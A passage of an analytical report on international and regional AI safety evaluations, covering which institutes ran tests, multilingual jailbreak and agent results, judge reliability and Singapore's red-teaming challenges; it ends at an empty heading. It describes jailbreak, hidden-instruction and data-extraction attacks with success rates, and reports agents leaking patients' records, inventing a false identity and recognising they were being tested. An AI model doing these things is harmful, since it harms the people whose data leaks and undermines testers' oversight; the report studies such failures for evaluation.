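Canada, a rich country, had a role very similar to Kenya's, so lack of money may not explain why Kenya's was limited. In the multilingual exercise, Canadian staff translated or checked questions in Cantonese and Farsi, rated the answers and wrote the analyses for both languages. In July they did similar work in Farsi and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. The records do not show Canada running a model in any exercise. They also don't show it writing new tasks, so Kenya had the larger part in the design.

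The table gives each member's main documented role in the two 2025 exercises. In the pilot, the three leaders ran the models, and nobody else's role is known.

| Institute | Multilingual and cybersecurity exercise (February) | Exercise on agents (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led; ran models | Led; ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led the cybersecurity part; ran models | Led the cybersecurity part; ran models |
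| Japan | Co-led; ran models | Translation, rating and analysis |
| Australia | Ran models | Ran models; added measures |
| France | Supplied a benchmark; rating and analysis | Ran models; supplied tasks and measures |
| South Korea | Translation, rating and analysis | Ran models; rating and analysis |
| EU AI Office | Comments on the analysis | Ran models |
| United States | Comments on the analysis | Did not take part |
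| Canada | Translation, rating and analysis | Translation, rating and analysis |
| Kenya | Rating and analysis | Wrote tasks; translation, rating and analysis |

Rich members often left it to others to run the models. Only four of the ten members ran any in the multilingual exercise, and six of nine did in the exercise on agents. France and South Korea ran none in February but did in July, while Japan ran some in February but none in July. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no documented run in any of the three exercises.

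A country can therefore end up in Kenya's position without being poor, though poverty could still explain why Kenya is there. Canada's institute is one of the four whose budgets Dias puts at $36.5 million or more, so it could presumably have run a few thousand questions. It may have decided that its language experts were more useful, whereas Kenya may have had no choice. Adan and colleagues accept that documents cannot show whether a country had a choice, and plan to interview participants. They could usefully ask whether anyone offered Kenya the chance to run its own tasks.

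Letting one institute run most of the tests also makes the results easier to compare across languages. If each country tested its own language on its own computers, a difference between the Kiswahili and Korean results might come from the settings rather than from the model. Japan and Australia repeated part of the multilingual exercise to check whether the computing environment affected the results. Kenya could have done the same in Kiswahili without making the main results harder to compare.

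### How far the finding follows from the definitions

Adan and colleagues admit that their definitions partly create the link between infrastructure and independence, because they treat the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They think the cases still show that design authority alone never raised independence above partial. But the coding rules guarantee that result too. A team is rated "partial" if it depends on infrastructure that somebody can withdraw, and they define control of infrastructure as holding resources that a provider cannot withdraw. A team without that control could not get a high rating, however freely it chose its tests and published the results.

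To test the claim properly, researchers would need a separate measure of independence, such as whether a team softened a finding, left out a sponsor's model, or failed to repeat a test after its credits expired. They could start with Uhura, because OpenAI gave the project free credits and employed several of its co-authors while the team tested OpenAI's models. The study describes such pressures but reports no case in which a provider punished an African team for its findings.

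The evidence on design authority alone is also limited. It comes from the two projects that ran no models and from Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench. The last three are all Masakhane projects, and D. I. Adelani is an author of each, so they are better evidence about one network than about African evaluators in general.

The totals depend partly on how the study coded credits from providers. Under its rule, such credits count as partial control of infrastructure. Lelapa's Microsoft credits were coded this way, but the three Masakhane benchmarks, which also relied on credits, were coded as externally controlled. The difference may be justified, since Lelapa had its own model while the Masakhane teams also needed access to models that companies owned. If the rule were applied equally to all four, there would be two dependent projects and six with constrained independence, instead of five and three.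 The number of projects rated independent would not change.

Evaluators' control also depends on the kind of model they use. Sunbird AI retrained an open speech recogniser, SAfriSenti's team adapted existing language models, and Lelapa trained its own. None of them needed a company's continuing permission to test a closed product. A university in California that tests a closed chatbot through an ordinary account would also lack infrastructure authority. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and outside evaluators in general. Adan and colleagues plan to apply their questions to evaluators in rich countries, which would show how much of the dependence is specific to Africa.

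Work recorded as "not documented" may still have happened, and the institutes that lead an exercise may describe their own work in more detail than other people's. This is less of a problem in Kenya's case. Seah and colleagues mention that France and South Korea ran their own variations of the fraud and leakage tests, so they would probably have mentioned Kenya if it had done so too. The evidence is weaker for the American and European roles in the multilingual exercise, which the study's coders graded as low.

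### The case against short-term project funding

All twelve projects ran on temporary resources. IrokoBench's team had to combine support from Oracle, OpenAI, Google, Cohere and the Lacuna Fund. AfroBench's team made a smaller version of the benchmark so that others could afford to run it.

Adan and colleagues argue that project money can pay for a good study but is poorly suited to oversight, which has to continue as models change. Uhura's team, for example, tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024. A teacher in Lagos needs results for the model her school uses now, and a grant that ended with the first paper won't pay for them.

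According to the study, a standing evaluator needs its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. None of the twelve projects documents all three. Computing credits would supply only the computing power, and only until the credits ran out.

Evaluators in richer countries also have trouble finding steady funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Pooling the money would make it harder for any one company to punish an evaluator. But the companies would still be paying for their own assessment, and a small team in Accra might never receive any of the money.

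Short grants do let a donor stop paying for poor work, and a permanent body can become slow or too close to its government. A five-year grant with an outside review before renewal would keep some of this accountability. At the $3,000 a month that the Buenos Aires hub budgeted for each post, five people would cost $900,000 over five years, excluding computing. That is slightly less than the $953,662 Open Philanthropy gave to Brazil's Condor Camp. Salaries in Nairobi or Accra may differ, but the comparison suggests that an ordinary donor could afford a small permanent team.

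### What the study recommends

For future joint exercises, Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead the work on at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including its scoring. They want each participant to get model access and computing directly, on written terms that last several years, and to be free to publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build. They also want organisers to check automated judges in every language.

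The researchers applied these conditions to Kenya's part in the exercise on agents. Kenya partly met the conditions on design, adequacy and independence, but did not meet the one on infrastructure. The public record did not show its terms of access.

The right to publish and reuse data would cost almost nothing, and direct access to an open model would cost little more. Giving each of the nine members a strand to lead is less practical, because they might produce nine small tests with different scoring rules. Taking turns as leader would be easier. Kenya could lead the next fraud test and set its scoring rules, with engineers from Singapore or Britain helping to run it.

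These changes would need another exercise, and Adan and colleagues found none published after the one on agents. According to UK AISI, the members' meeting in Seoul in July 2026 covered evaluation tools, open questions about testing agents, and shared guidance.

Outside the joint exercises, the study recommends that developers and cloud companies provide renewable access over several years, including access to a model's internals where a test requires it. It also recommends that governments and international bodies fund permanent African institutions with dedicated computing and the authority to set their own priorities. Funding these institutions would cost the most, but it is the only recommendation that would pay for the staff needed to use better access.

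### AEF-1 and its weaknesses

Adan and colleagues also compared the projects with AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, released it in late 2025. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce announced a launch event in San Diego with eight speakers, all from American universities or organisations.

AEF-1 requires that evaluators have access to the model and enough computing power and time to explore and refine a test. They must be free to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. The company whose system they assess may not control their organisation or finances, and they must disclose conflicts of interest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard also covers recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict) and pay that depends on the result.

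None of the eight projects with an African evaluator documented all of these conditions. Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti came closest, and funding limited them more than any provider did. Adan and colleagues concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would pass, and that AEF-1, which covers external tests of companies' systems, fits some of their cases badly. The result therefore doesn't show that African evaluations are worse than others.

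Their main criticism is that organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure wrote most of the standard. AEF-1 can help a reader judge a finished evaluation, but it does not help a team in Kampala get the access it needs to run one.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for much more access. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls on frontier companies to host outside evaluators and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the African study, signed it. The signatories also ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which is close to what Adan and colleagues want. But few African teams could place staff inside a company in San Francisco. They would benefit more from the broader access for independent researchers that the letter also recommends.

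Others consider AEF-1 too weak even for the organisations that wrote it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that its checklist covers evaluators' current work for the company they assess or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an American evaluation group, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. METR's staff had contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

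Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. This weakness matters most to teams that have to reapply for credits after every project. Teams with no shares in the company and no job offer from it may pass the conflict-of-interest checks easily but still worry that a harsh report will lose them the next round of credits. Disclosure alone would not remove that worry, but a contract could help by guaranteeing evaluators access to the next few versions of a model, whatever they found in the first.

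## Joint tests of the same models in many languages

In its joint exercises, the International Network put the same questions to the same models in several languages, so the results are good evidence on whether safeguards that work in English also work in Kiswahili or Malay. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods and presented the scores only as indications. The November 2024 pilot was a small trial on one model, so the detailed results come from the two 2025 exercises.

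### The multilingual test of February 2025

The institutes tested two openly released models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts came from three existing benchmarks and covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its rules). People and translation software produced more than 6,000 new translations. Human raters and a third model both judged the answers, and the human labels counted when the two disagreed.

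Mean acceptability was 85.1 per cent for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model received which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in lower-resource languages, but every language in the comparison stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result.

The differences were much larger for some kinds of harm. Both models protected intellectual property better than they resisted jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. The Korean team compared its results with the English ones prompt by prompt and found 127 cases in which an attack worked in only one of the two languages, 98 of them in Korean. If the safeguards were equally strong in both languages, the split would be close to even.

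The models looked almost as safe in French as in English, with an average gap of about one point. But both did 8 to 10 points worse in French on the jailbreak prompts, and 6 to 8 points better on questions about private information. There were only 36 of those questions, so that gain is two or three answers per model.

English scored surprisingly low on privacy, about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. A case from the Telugu tests suggests a possible reason, which is that a model may try harder to help in English and so do more harm. Asked in English for a named pupil's exam results, a model requested more details so that it could help, which the rater marked as unacceptable. Both models refused the same request in Telugu on privacy grounds.

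In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a category. A ministry in Nairobi would have had more reason to worry about which of them it bought than about the average gap between Kiswahili and English.

### Where the judge and the raters disagreed

The judge disagreed with the raters on 18.9 per cent of labels in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The rate was also above 5 per cent in Farsi, French and Korean, but not in Kiswahili.

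The judge and the rater disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, one model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the rater rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. In Telugu, another model described step by step how to run a fake advertisement featuring a company's spokesperson, then added a short passage on ethics, and the judge accepted that answer too. Both models had refused the same requests in English.

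These percentages may overstate how often the judge was wrong about safety. The French team found that the judge and raters agreed on acceptability in 97 per cent of tasks but disagreed in about 8 per cent on whether an answer was a refusal. The second figure is close to the 8.3 per cent that Vij and colleagues give for French overall. The published rates therefore probably include some disputes about refusals, which matter less than missed harms.

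The Japanese team published its counts for 400 answers from each model, which makes the effect on safety clearer. For one model, raters found 81 unacceptable answers. The judge flagged 41 of these and no others, so its acceptability figure was 89.8 per cent, ten points above the raters'. For the other model, it flagged 11 of the 30 answers that raters found unacceptable. The gap between the two models was almost 13 points by the raters' labels but only 7.5 points by the judge's.

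An error like this can also distort comparisons between languages. The Japanese row below uses the real counts for the first model, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| 400 answers in each language | Unacceptable to raters | Flagged by judge | Acceptability, raters | Acceptability, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45 | 41, all correctly | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Japanese (real counts) | 81 | 41, all correctly | 79.8% | 89.8% |
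| Language X | 45 | 22, all correctly | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Language Y | 45 | 77, of which 41 correctly | 88.8% | 80.8% |

The judge's scores would show no gap between English and Japanese, although the raters found a gap of nine points. The scores would also make language X look safer than English and language Y look more dangerous, even though all three are equally safe.

Evaluators can correct for this if they know how often the judge errs. Suppose *u* is the true share of unacceptable answers, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share *us* + (1 − *u*)*f* of all answers, so *u* equals the flagged share minus *f*, divided by *s* − *f*. In the Japanese case, the judge flagged 10.25 per cent, *s* was 0.51 and *f* was zero, which gives the correct 20.25 per cent. Each language needs its own sample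 of human labels, because using the hypothetical English value of *s*, 0.91, for Japanese would give about 11 per cent.

Human labels have faults too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. The Farsi and Telugu answers each had only one rater. The Japanese team pointed out that raters could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. This may have drawn their labels towards the judge's and made the disagreement between raters and judge look smaller than it was.

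### Translation, local law and the language of the reply

Canada's Cantonese rater, who judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, found that some prompts no longer tested misuse. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016, 50 years after his death. People in Canada can now copy the poem freely, so supplying it is not misuse. The prompt would still be valid in Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death.

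The rater also questioned one of the shared rules. A model had explained how to make fake videos of a public figure to spread false news, but under the guidelines the answer was acceptable because it included a warning. The rater followed the guidelines and recorded the objection. The problem would not have been visible from the acceptability rate alone.

Small changes in wording also altered what the prompts tested. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay translation used a more neutral word meaning "copy". A model that complied with the Malay prompt might have refused if the verb had been harsher. The Farsi prompts were formal, although people often write to chatbots informally.

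Models often replied in a different language from the prompt. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42 per cent entirely in Mandarin. More than three-quarters of one model's replies to Telugu prompts were in English. Such a reply may be harmless, but it is of little use to somebody who reads only Telugu and is doubtful evidence of how the model behaves when it writes in Telugu.

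Incomprehensible or irrelevant answers could also count as harmless. The Telugu team thought the safest response to most of its prompts would have been to admit not understanding the language, but the models rarely did this. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly argues that multilingual benchmarks can confuse bad grammar with a safety result, and that by scoring only refusals, they miss answers that implicitly accept a dangerous premise.

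### The test of agents in July 2025

In the next exercise, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. The tasks concerned fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and the agents used simulated tools. By the Kenyan team's count, 93 of the 156 tasks had a malicious request, 38 had an innocent request but a harmful instruction hidden in something the agent read, and 25 had an innocent request that an agent could easily handle carelessly.

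Seah and colleagues report pass rates that ranged by language from about 33 to 57 per cent for one agent (average about 46) and from about 14 to 35 per cent for the other (average about 23). These rates are far below the acceptability rates in the multilingual test, which suggests that safeguards are weaker when a model can act. But the two exercises used different models and tasks, and an agent could fail the agent test without doing any harm. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

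English had a slight advantage overall, but no language was consistently safer or less safe. In Kiswahili, the stronger agent passed 50.6 per cent of the tasks and the weaker one 19.9 per cent. The weaker agent refused none of the 29 malicious requests for sensitive information. The stronger one did better but agreed to share patients' records "for research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

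With 156 tasks, the margin of error on a pass rate near 50 per cent is about eight points, so small differences between languages mean little. The stronger agent's score in English varies between the national teams' chapters, from 57.1 per cent in the Farsi chapter to about 60 per cent in the French and Korean ones, perhaps because the teams differed in how they treated answers that nobody could classify. The results for each language also come from a single run.

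The Farsi team explained how a lack of ability can look like safety. One agent seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The team suspected it was worse at following instructions in Farsi, since it often started a harmful task and failed to finish it. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. If so, a weak model's good safety score in Lao or Hausa could give false reassurance about its successor.

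Two judges scored the agents this time. One disagreed with the raters in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. On leaks in Kiswahili, each judge disagreed with the Kenyan raters about 45 per cent of the time. The raters had passed only 38 per cent of those answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them more often than either judge did.

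Errors could also cancel out. The Japanese team's percentages for one agent in English work out as follows:

| Type of task | Tasks | Passed by raters | Passed by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Innocent request, hidden instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Innocent request, easy to mishandle | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The overall pass rate was the same, but the judge was far too lenient about malicious requests and far too strict about hidden instructions. The French team recommended reporting each type of task separately, which would have exposed both errors.

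Agents sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. In the English tests, raters noticed this at least twice with one agent and five times with the other. One agent created a false identity while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. Mistranslated tools, where a name is changed in the task but not in the code, could make a simulation even less convincing.

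The exercise included a separate cybersecurity test of two openly released models on 119 hacking puzzles. The choice of puzzle set affected success rates more than any setting the institutes varied. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues caution that this may not hold for more capable models, which fits the British institute's later warning that tests that use little compute can underestimate such models.

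### What tests of newer models have found

Developers have replaced the models in both exercises, and the simplest weakness, answering harmful requests once they are translated, has largely gone. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) traces the change in Swahili. In a study from the early years of chatbots, translating harmful requests into Swahili produced unsafe answers about 83 per cent of the time. When Marx and Dunaiski repeated that kind of attack on commercial models in 2026, it mostly failed. But attacks spread over several turns still succeeded in roughly 42 to 71 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and language. A benchmark of single questions, like the one the institutes used in February 2025, would miss most of the weakness to these longer attacks.

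Other 2026 tests still find large gaps on single prompts. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent of harmful prompts in English but only 35 to 55 per cent in four West African languages. With only 14 prompts per language, each prompt changes the rate by about seven percentage points. According to Onuoha and colleagues, one person wrote the Hausa prompts and no other native speaker reviewed them. These limits make the exact size of the gap unreliable, though it is too wide to dismiss.

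*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that the gap between languages depends heavily on the model. Attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 18 per cent of the time in English and 41 per cent in Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B were each 15 points more vulnerable in Nigerian Pidgin than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about equally safe in all three languages. An older multilingual model, Aya 101, seemed 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English, but the paper warns against treating such a result as good news without checking the answers. All of these models were old when the paper appeared in October.

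A test of more recent models suggests the same. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models access to tools and made harmful requests in seven languages, including Igbo, Swahili and Lao. When the models answered without using a tool, only 2 per cent of the answers were harmful. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, answered between 1.7 and 24.5 per cent of harmful requests directly, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo. Qwen 3.5 27B, also open, gave harmful answers only after using a tool. The paper also found that some models with low rates of harm had failed to understand the request, as the Farsi team had suspected of its agents.

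Laboratories publish the methods and results of their pre-release tests in system cards, such as Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to an online summary, *Section 8*, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84 per cent of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of these languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, so the result does not show whether the model is as safe in Kiswahili, Hausa or Javanese. Despite the high average, the model also failed on more than 25 per cent of requests about illegal and controlled substances.

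A model can refuse equally well in every language and still behave differently in other ways. Anthropic studied the values Claude expresses and found it warmest in Hindi and more inclined to question assumptions in English and Russian, according to The Decoder. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that in Indonesian, Claude tended to carry out requests without mentioning its own uncertainty. A test of refusals would not detect this, but for a parent in Jakarta asking about a child's fever, a confident wrong answer could be more dangerous than a failure to refuse.

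### Why safeguards are weaker in some languages

As early as 2023, *All Languages Matter* tested four widely used models and found more unsafe answers in languages other than English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research.

A shortage of good data is one likely cause. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets, used for training or testing, that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. They checked each language separately because a dataset advertised as covering 14 languages may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili, and none on self-harm in Hausa even in translation. People often discuss both subjects indirectly, so translated English phrases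 may not reflect how a Hausa speaker would raise them.

Kenya's work on agents does not fill this gap, because its tasks concern fraud and leaked information. A buyer who heard that a government institute had tested models in Kiswahili might wrongly assume that the tests covered responses to suicidal users.

Some datasets are smaller than they look. One Swahili collection of 101,014 items combines three older collections, so testing a model on all four does not produce four independent results. Only 300 of the 986 prompts described for a Hausa benchmark had been released. The audit found just one source of longer conversations in Hausa and Swahili, and it was synthetic and machine-translated. Onuoha and colleagues link this shortage to the success of attacks over several turns. The explanation is plausible, but companies also train on private data, which an audit of public datasets cannot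 cover.

The audit found original misinformation data in Swahili, written around a Kenyan election, but none in French, even though French has far more text. This suggests that a small research community with a pressing local reason can fill a gap that larger ones have left.

Poor data also affects the tools used to detect harm. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers, models that check whether a conversation breaks a set of rules, and found that all of them scored highest in English. This supports the evidence that automated judges are less reliable in African languages, but part of the difference may come from the benchmark. According to Onuoha and colleagues, the benchmark's Hausa rules scored 66 on its own measure of translation quality, below the pass mark of 70, while the Swahili rules scored 93. A classifier could therefore fail in Hausa because the rules made little sense.

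Translating more safety data may not be enough to make models safe in low-resource languages. *The Language Barrier* (2024) trained a model on the same safety data translated into different languages. Training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers, but training in low-resource languages helped little or not at all. A model that has seen very little Igbo may be unable to learn much from safety data in Igbo. The models were much weaker than today's, so the result may no longer hold.

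*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers a different explanation. By examining models' internal calculations, the researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in lower-resource languages, even when the models failed to refuse, though the signal was weaker than in high-resource languages. If this holds for larger models, developers could strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing, which might need less new data than teaching a model to recognise harm separately in each language.

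*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a cheaper way to produce safety training data, using templates that developers can fill in many languages. The paper also checks whether the trained models wrongly refuse harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, including in 16 languages left out of the training. Without this check, a model could get a perfect safety score in Amharic by refusing everything, including a mother's question about which medicines to keep away from her child.

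## Tests written by people from the region

The International Network's translated prompts can show whether a known attack works in Kiswahili, but people elsewhere chose which harms to test for. In late 2024, Singapore's IMDA and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence instead brought together 54 experts from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam to decide which stereotypes mattered in their own countries and then look for them in the output of four language models.

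### What local experts added in 2024

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how the experts drew up their lists. The organisers started from the categories in BBQ, the American bias benchmark. Participants supplied examples in English and their own languages, and each country's group voted for its three most worrying categories.

Geography, which BBQ lacks, was among the top three categories in five of the nine countries. India added caste. South Korea added physical appearance as a category of its own, although BBQ already covered it. Vietnam chose age, but the bias its experts described favours older people over younger ones. No country put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, so a local vote can also remove harms from a test, especially when the people they affect do not take part.

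The participants tested Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which the research programme AI Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. Each country's participants tested three of the four models, which were given code names. They were to act like ordinary users, not attackers.

Some of the faults they found would be hard for an outsider to notice. One model wrote a scene in a Singapore prison and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, matching local ethnic stereotypes. Another model repeated a false and insulting meaning for a Thai idiom about people who have grown shrewd with experience.

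In half a day the participants submitted 2,209 answers that they considered biased, and annotators accepted 1,335. IMDA emphasises that 86.1 per cent of the accepted cases took a single prompt. But participants had an incentive to keep their conversations short, because a case earned three points if it took one prompt, two if it took two, one if it took three and none if it took more. The result shows that one ordinary question can produce a stereotype, but not how often that happens.

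Some accepted cases may not have been bias. Several prompts forced a model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked whichever came first. The organisers suggest reversing the order in future tests to check this. Annotators also struggled with borderline answers. In one case a model suggested towns in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner, and a participant objected that it had left out other regions. IMDA points out that many people there do look for a partner from their own region.

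IMDA describes the participants as experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, but some also came from AI organisations. The University of Tokyo (2024) lists Japan's AI safety institute, a national research centre for language models and the Japan Deep Learning Association among the employers of the six Japanese participants. This makes it hard to separate the contribution of local knowledge from that of testing experience.

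### Why 69.4 per cent is not a failure rate

Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the accepted cases and English for 30.6 per cent. The full figures don't support concluding from this split that the models were more than twice as biased in regional languages.

| 2024 challenge, in person | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers submitted as biased | 829 | 1,380 |
| Answers accepted by annotators | 408 | 927 |
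| Share of submissions accepted | 49.2% | 67.2% |
| Share of all accepted cases | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Total attempts | Not published | Not published |

A failure rate is the number of biased answers divided by the number of attempts, including those where the model behaved well and nobody submitted anything. If participants had made 2,000 attempts in English and 4,544 in regional languages, the models would have failed 20.4 per cent of the time in both. The rates would be equal for any totals if participants made about 2.3 times as many attempts in regional languages as in English. That ratio is quite possible, since they submitted about 1.7 times as many answers in regional languages as in English.

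The acceptance rates of 49.2 and 67.2 per cent do not solve the problem. They cover only the answers participants chose to submit, although IMDA at one point describes such a rate as the share of all prompts that worked. IMDA staff marked the English answers, while each country's own annotator marked those in its language, so a strict marker in Singapore and a lenient one in Hanoi could produce a gap even if the models behaved identically.

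Fluency matters too, as IMDA acknowledges. Someone who thinks in Thai will probably write more revealing questions in Thai than in English. Participants could reuse their English prompts in the regional-language exercise, and a prompt that failed in English still earned points if it worked in the regional language. Some of the models did not officially support every language they were tested in.

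An online round in December had 308 participants from seven countries. Annotators accepted 1,887 of its 3,104 submissions, or 61 per cent, almost the same share as in the first round. This round has no published count of attempts either.

The challenge also had no foreign participants for comparison. Local people noticed the fault in the prison scene, but nobody tested how many such faults a team from London would miss when looking for bias in Singapore.

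### The 2026 challenge on leaked data

IMDA held a second challenge in January 2026 with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste. This time they tested whether applications would leak confidential data. The Singaporean security company Terra Systems worked with IMDA on seven simulated applications, each with a hidden piece of text that participants tried to obtain. They attempted the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language, with equal time for each. Each country's applications used either Google's Gemma 3 27B or a version of it that AI Singapore had adapted for Southeast Asia.

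The early summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), gave one comparison between languages. A participant working in English needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get an application's hidden text, but got it at once in Khmer with one simple question.

IMDA's full *Challenge Report* (2026), published in June, differs from the summary. It counts 58 attempts instead of 58 techniques, and it describes the participant asking the same question in both languages, whereas the summary describes a logical argument that eventually worked in English. Both versions describe one person's experience with one application. In the full report, the same Khmer question also failed once and succeeded once when only the hidden text had changed, so the instant success may have been luck.

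Unlike the 2024 report, this one gives success rates per attempt:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the purpose of a request | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Exploiting how a model splits text into fragments | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appealing to social or cultural conventions | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as a legitimate task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The simple average of the four rates is 38.4 per cent in English and 46.2 per cent in regional languages. Nearly all of the gap comes from attacks on how a model splits text. Without them, the averages are 44.0 and 44.1 per cent. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) overstates the result by reporting that the applications were far more secure in English.

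Attacks using social or cultural conventions ought to benefit most from local knowledge, yet they worked less often in regional languages. The difference may be real, or it may come from too few attempts. IMDA does not report how many attempts each rate is based on, and its regional figures average the results from all 14 countries, which could hide a very weak result in Lao behind a strong one in Japanese.

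The Singaporean participants noticed that everyday Malay worked better on the applications than formal Malay translated directly from English. IMDA doesn't say how often they tried each. Vietnamese participants found a weakness within half an hour, but prompts in Vietnamese did not work as well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. A team that tests only in Vietnamese may therefore learn little about applications in Malay.

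The 2026 design is better than the earlier one because the same people attempted the same tasks in both languages, but neither design compares local testers with foreign ones.

Local people can also contribute outside competitions by testing real products. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, tested a chatbot for bank staff in a programme run by IMDA. According to GovInsider, the chatbot was supposed to explain employee benefits, but when testers asked about the stock market in Thai, it named particular shares in what could pass for investment advice. The testers also used English, Thai written in Roman letters, and a mixture of Thai and English. Bank staff might well write in any of these, but a translated benchmark would usually cover only standard Thai.

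### What makes a test local

Test items can be local in their language, their subject or their authors. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 subcategories of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws rather than on the categories of an English original.

Translation can also make a benchmark look larger than it is. *SEALGuard* (2025) translated 29,604 English prompts into nine Southeast Asian languages and counted 296,040 prompts in total. The translations are useful for comparing languages, but the benchmark still contains 29,604 different requests.

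Some English test items lose their meaning when translated. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) describes awkward phrasing and insults from the wrong culture in a set of English hate speech translated into Portuguese. For example, the American stereotype linking Black people with watermelon means nothing to most Brazilians, so checking whether a model repeats it in Portuguese tests for American racism.

African authorship does not guarantee local content either. IrokoBench consists of translated English tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. Uhura consists of translated science questions and a translation of TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Okolo criticised, and AfroBench collects existing tests. These benchmarks mostly measure ability. Only Uhura's TruthfulQA questions, which cover common falsehoods, come close to testing safety, so none of the three can show whether local safety tests find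 more.

Researchers often write local safety prompts in English first. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, researchers prepared 400 English prompts about four kinds of harm relevant to Nigeria, then translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. This method covers local subjects and lets researchers compare languages. It is less likely to catch failures that depend on an idiom, such as the Thai one in Singapore's challenge, because people writing in English are unlikely to think of the idiom.

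### Southeast Asian languages and taboos

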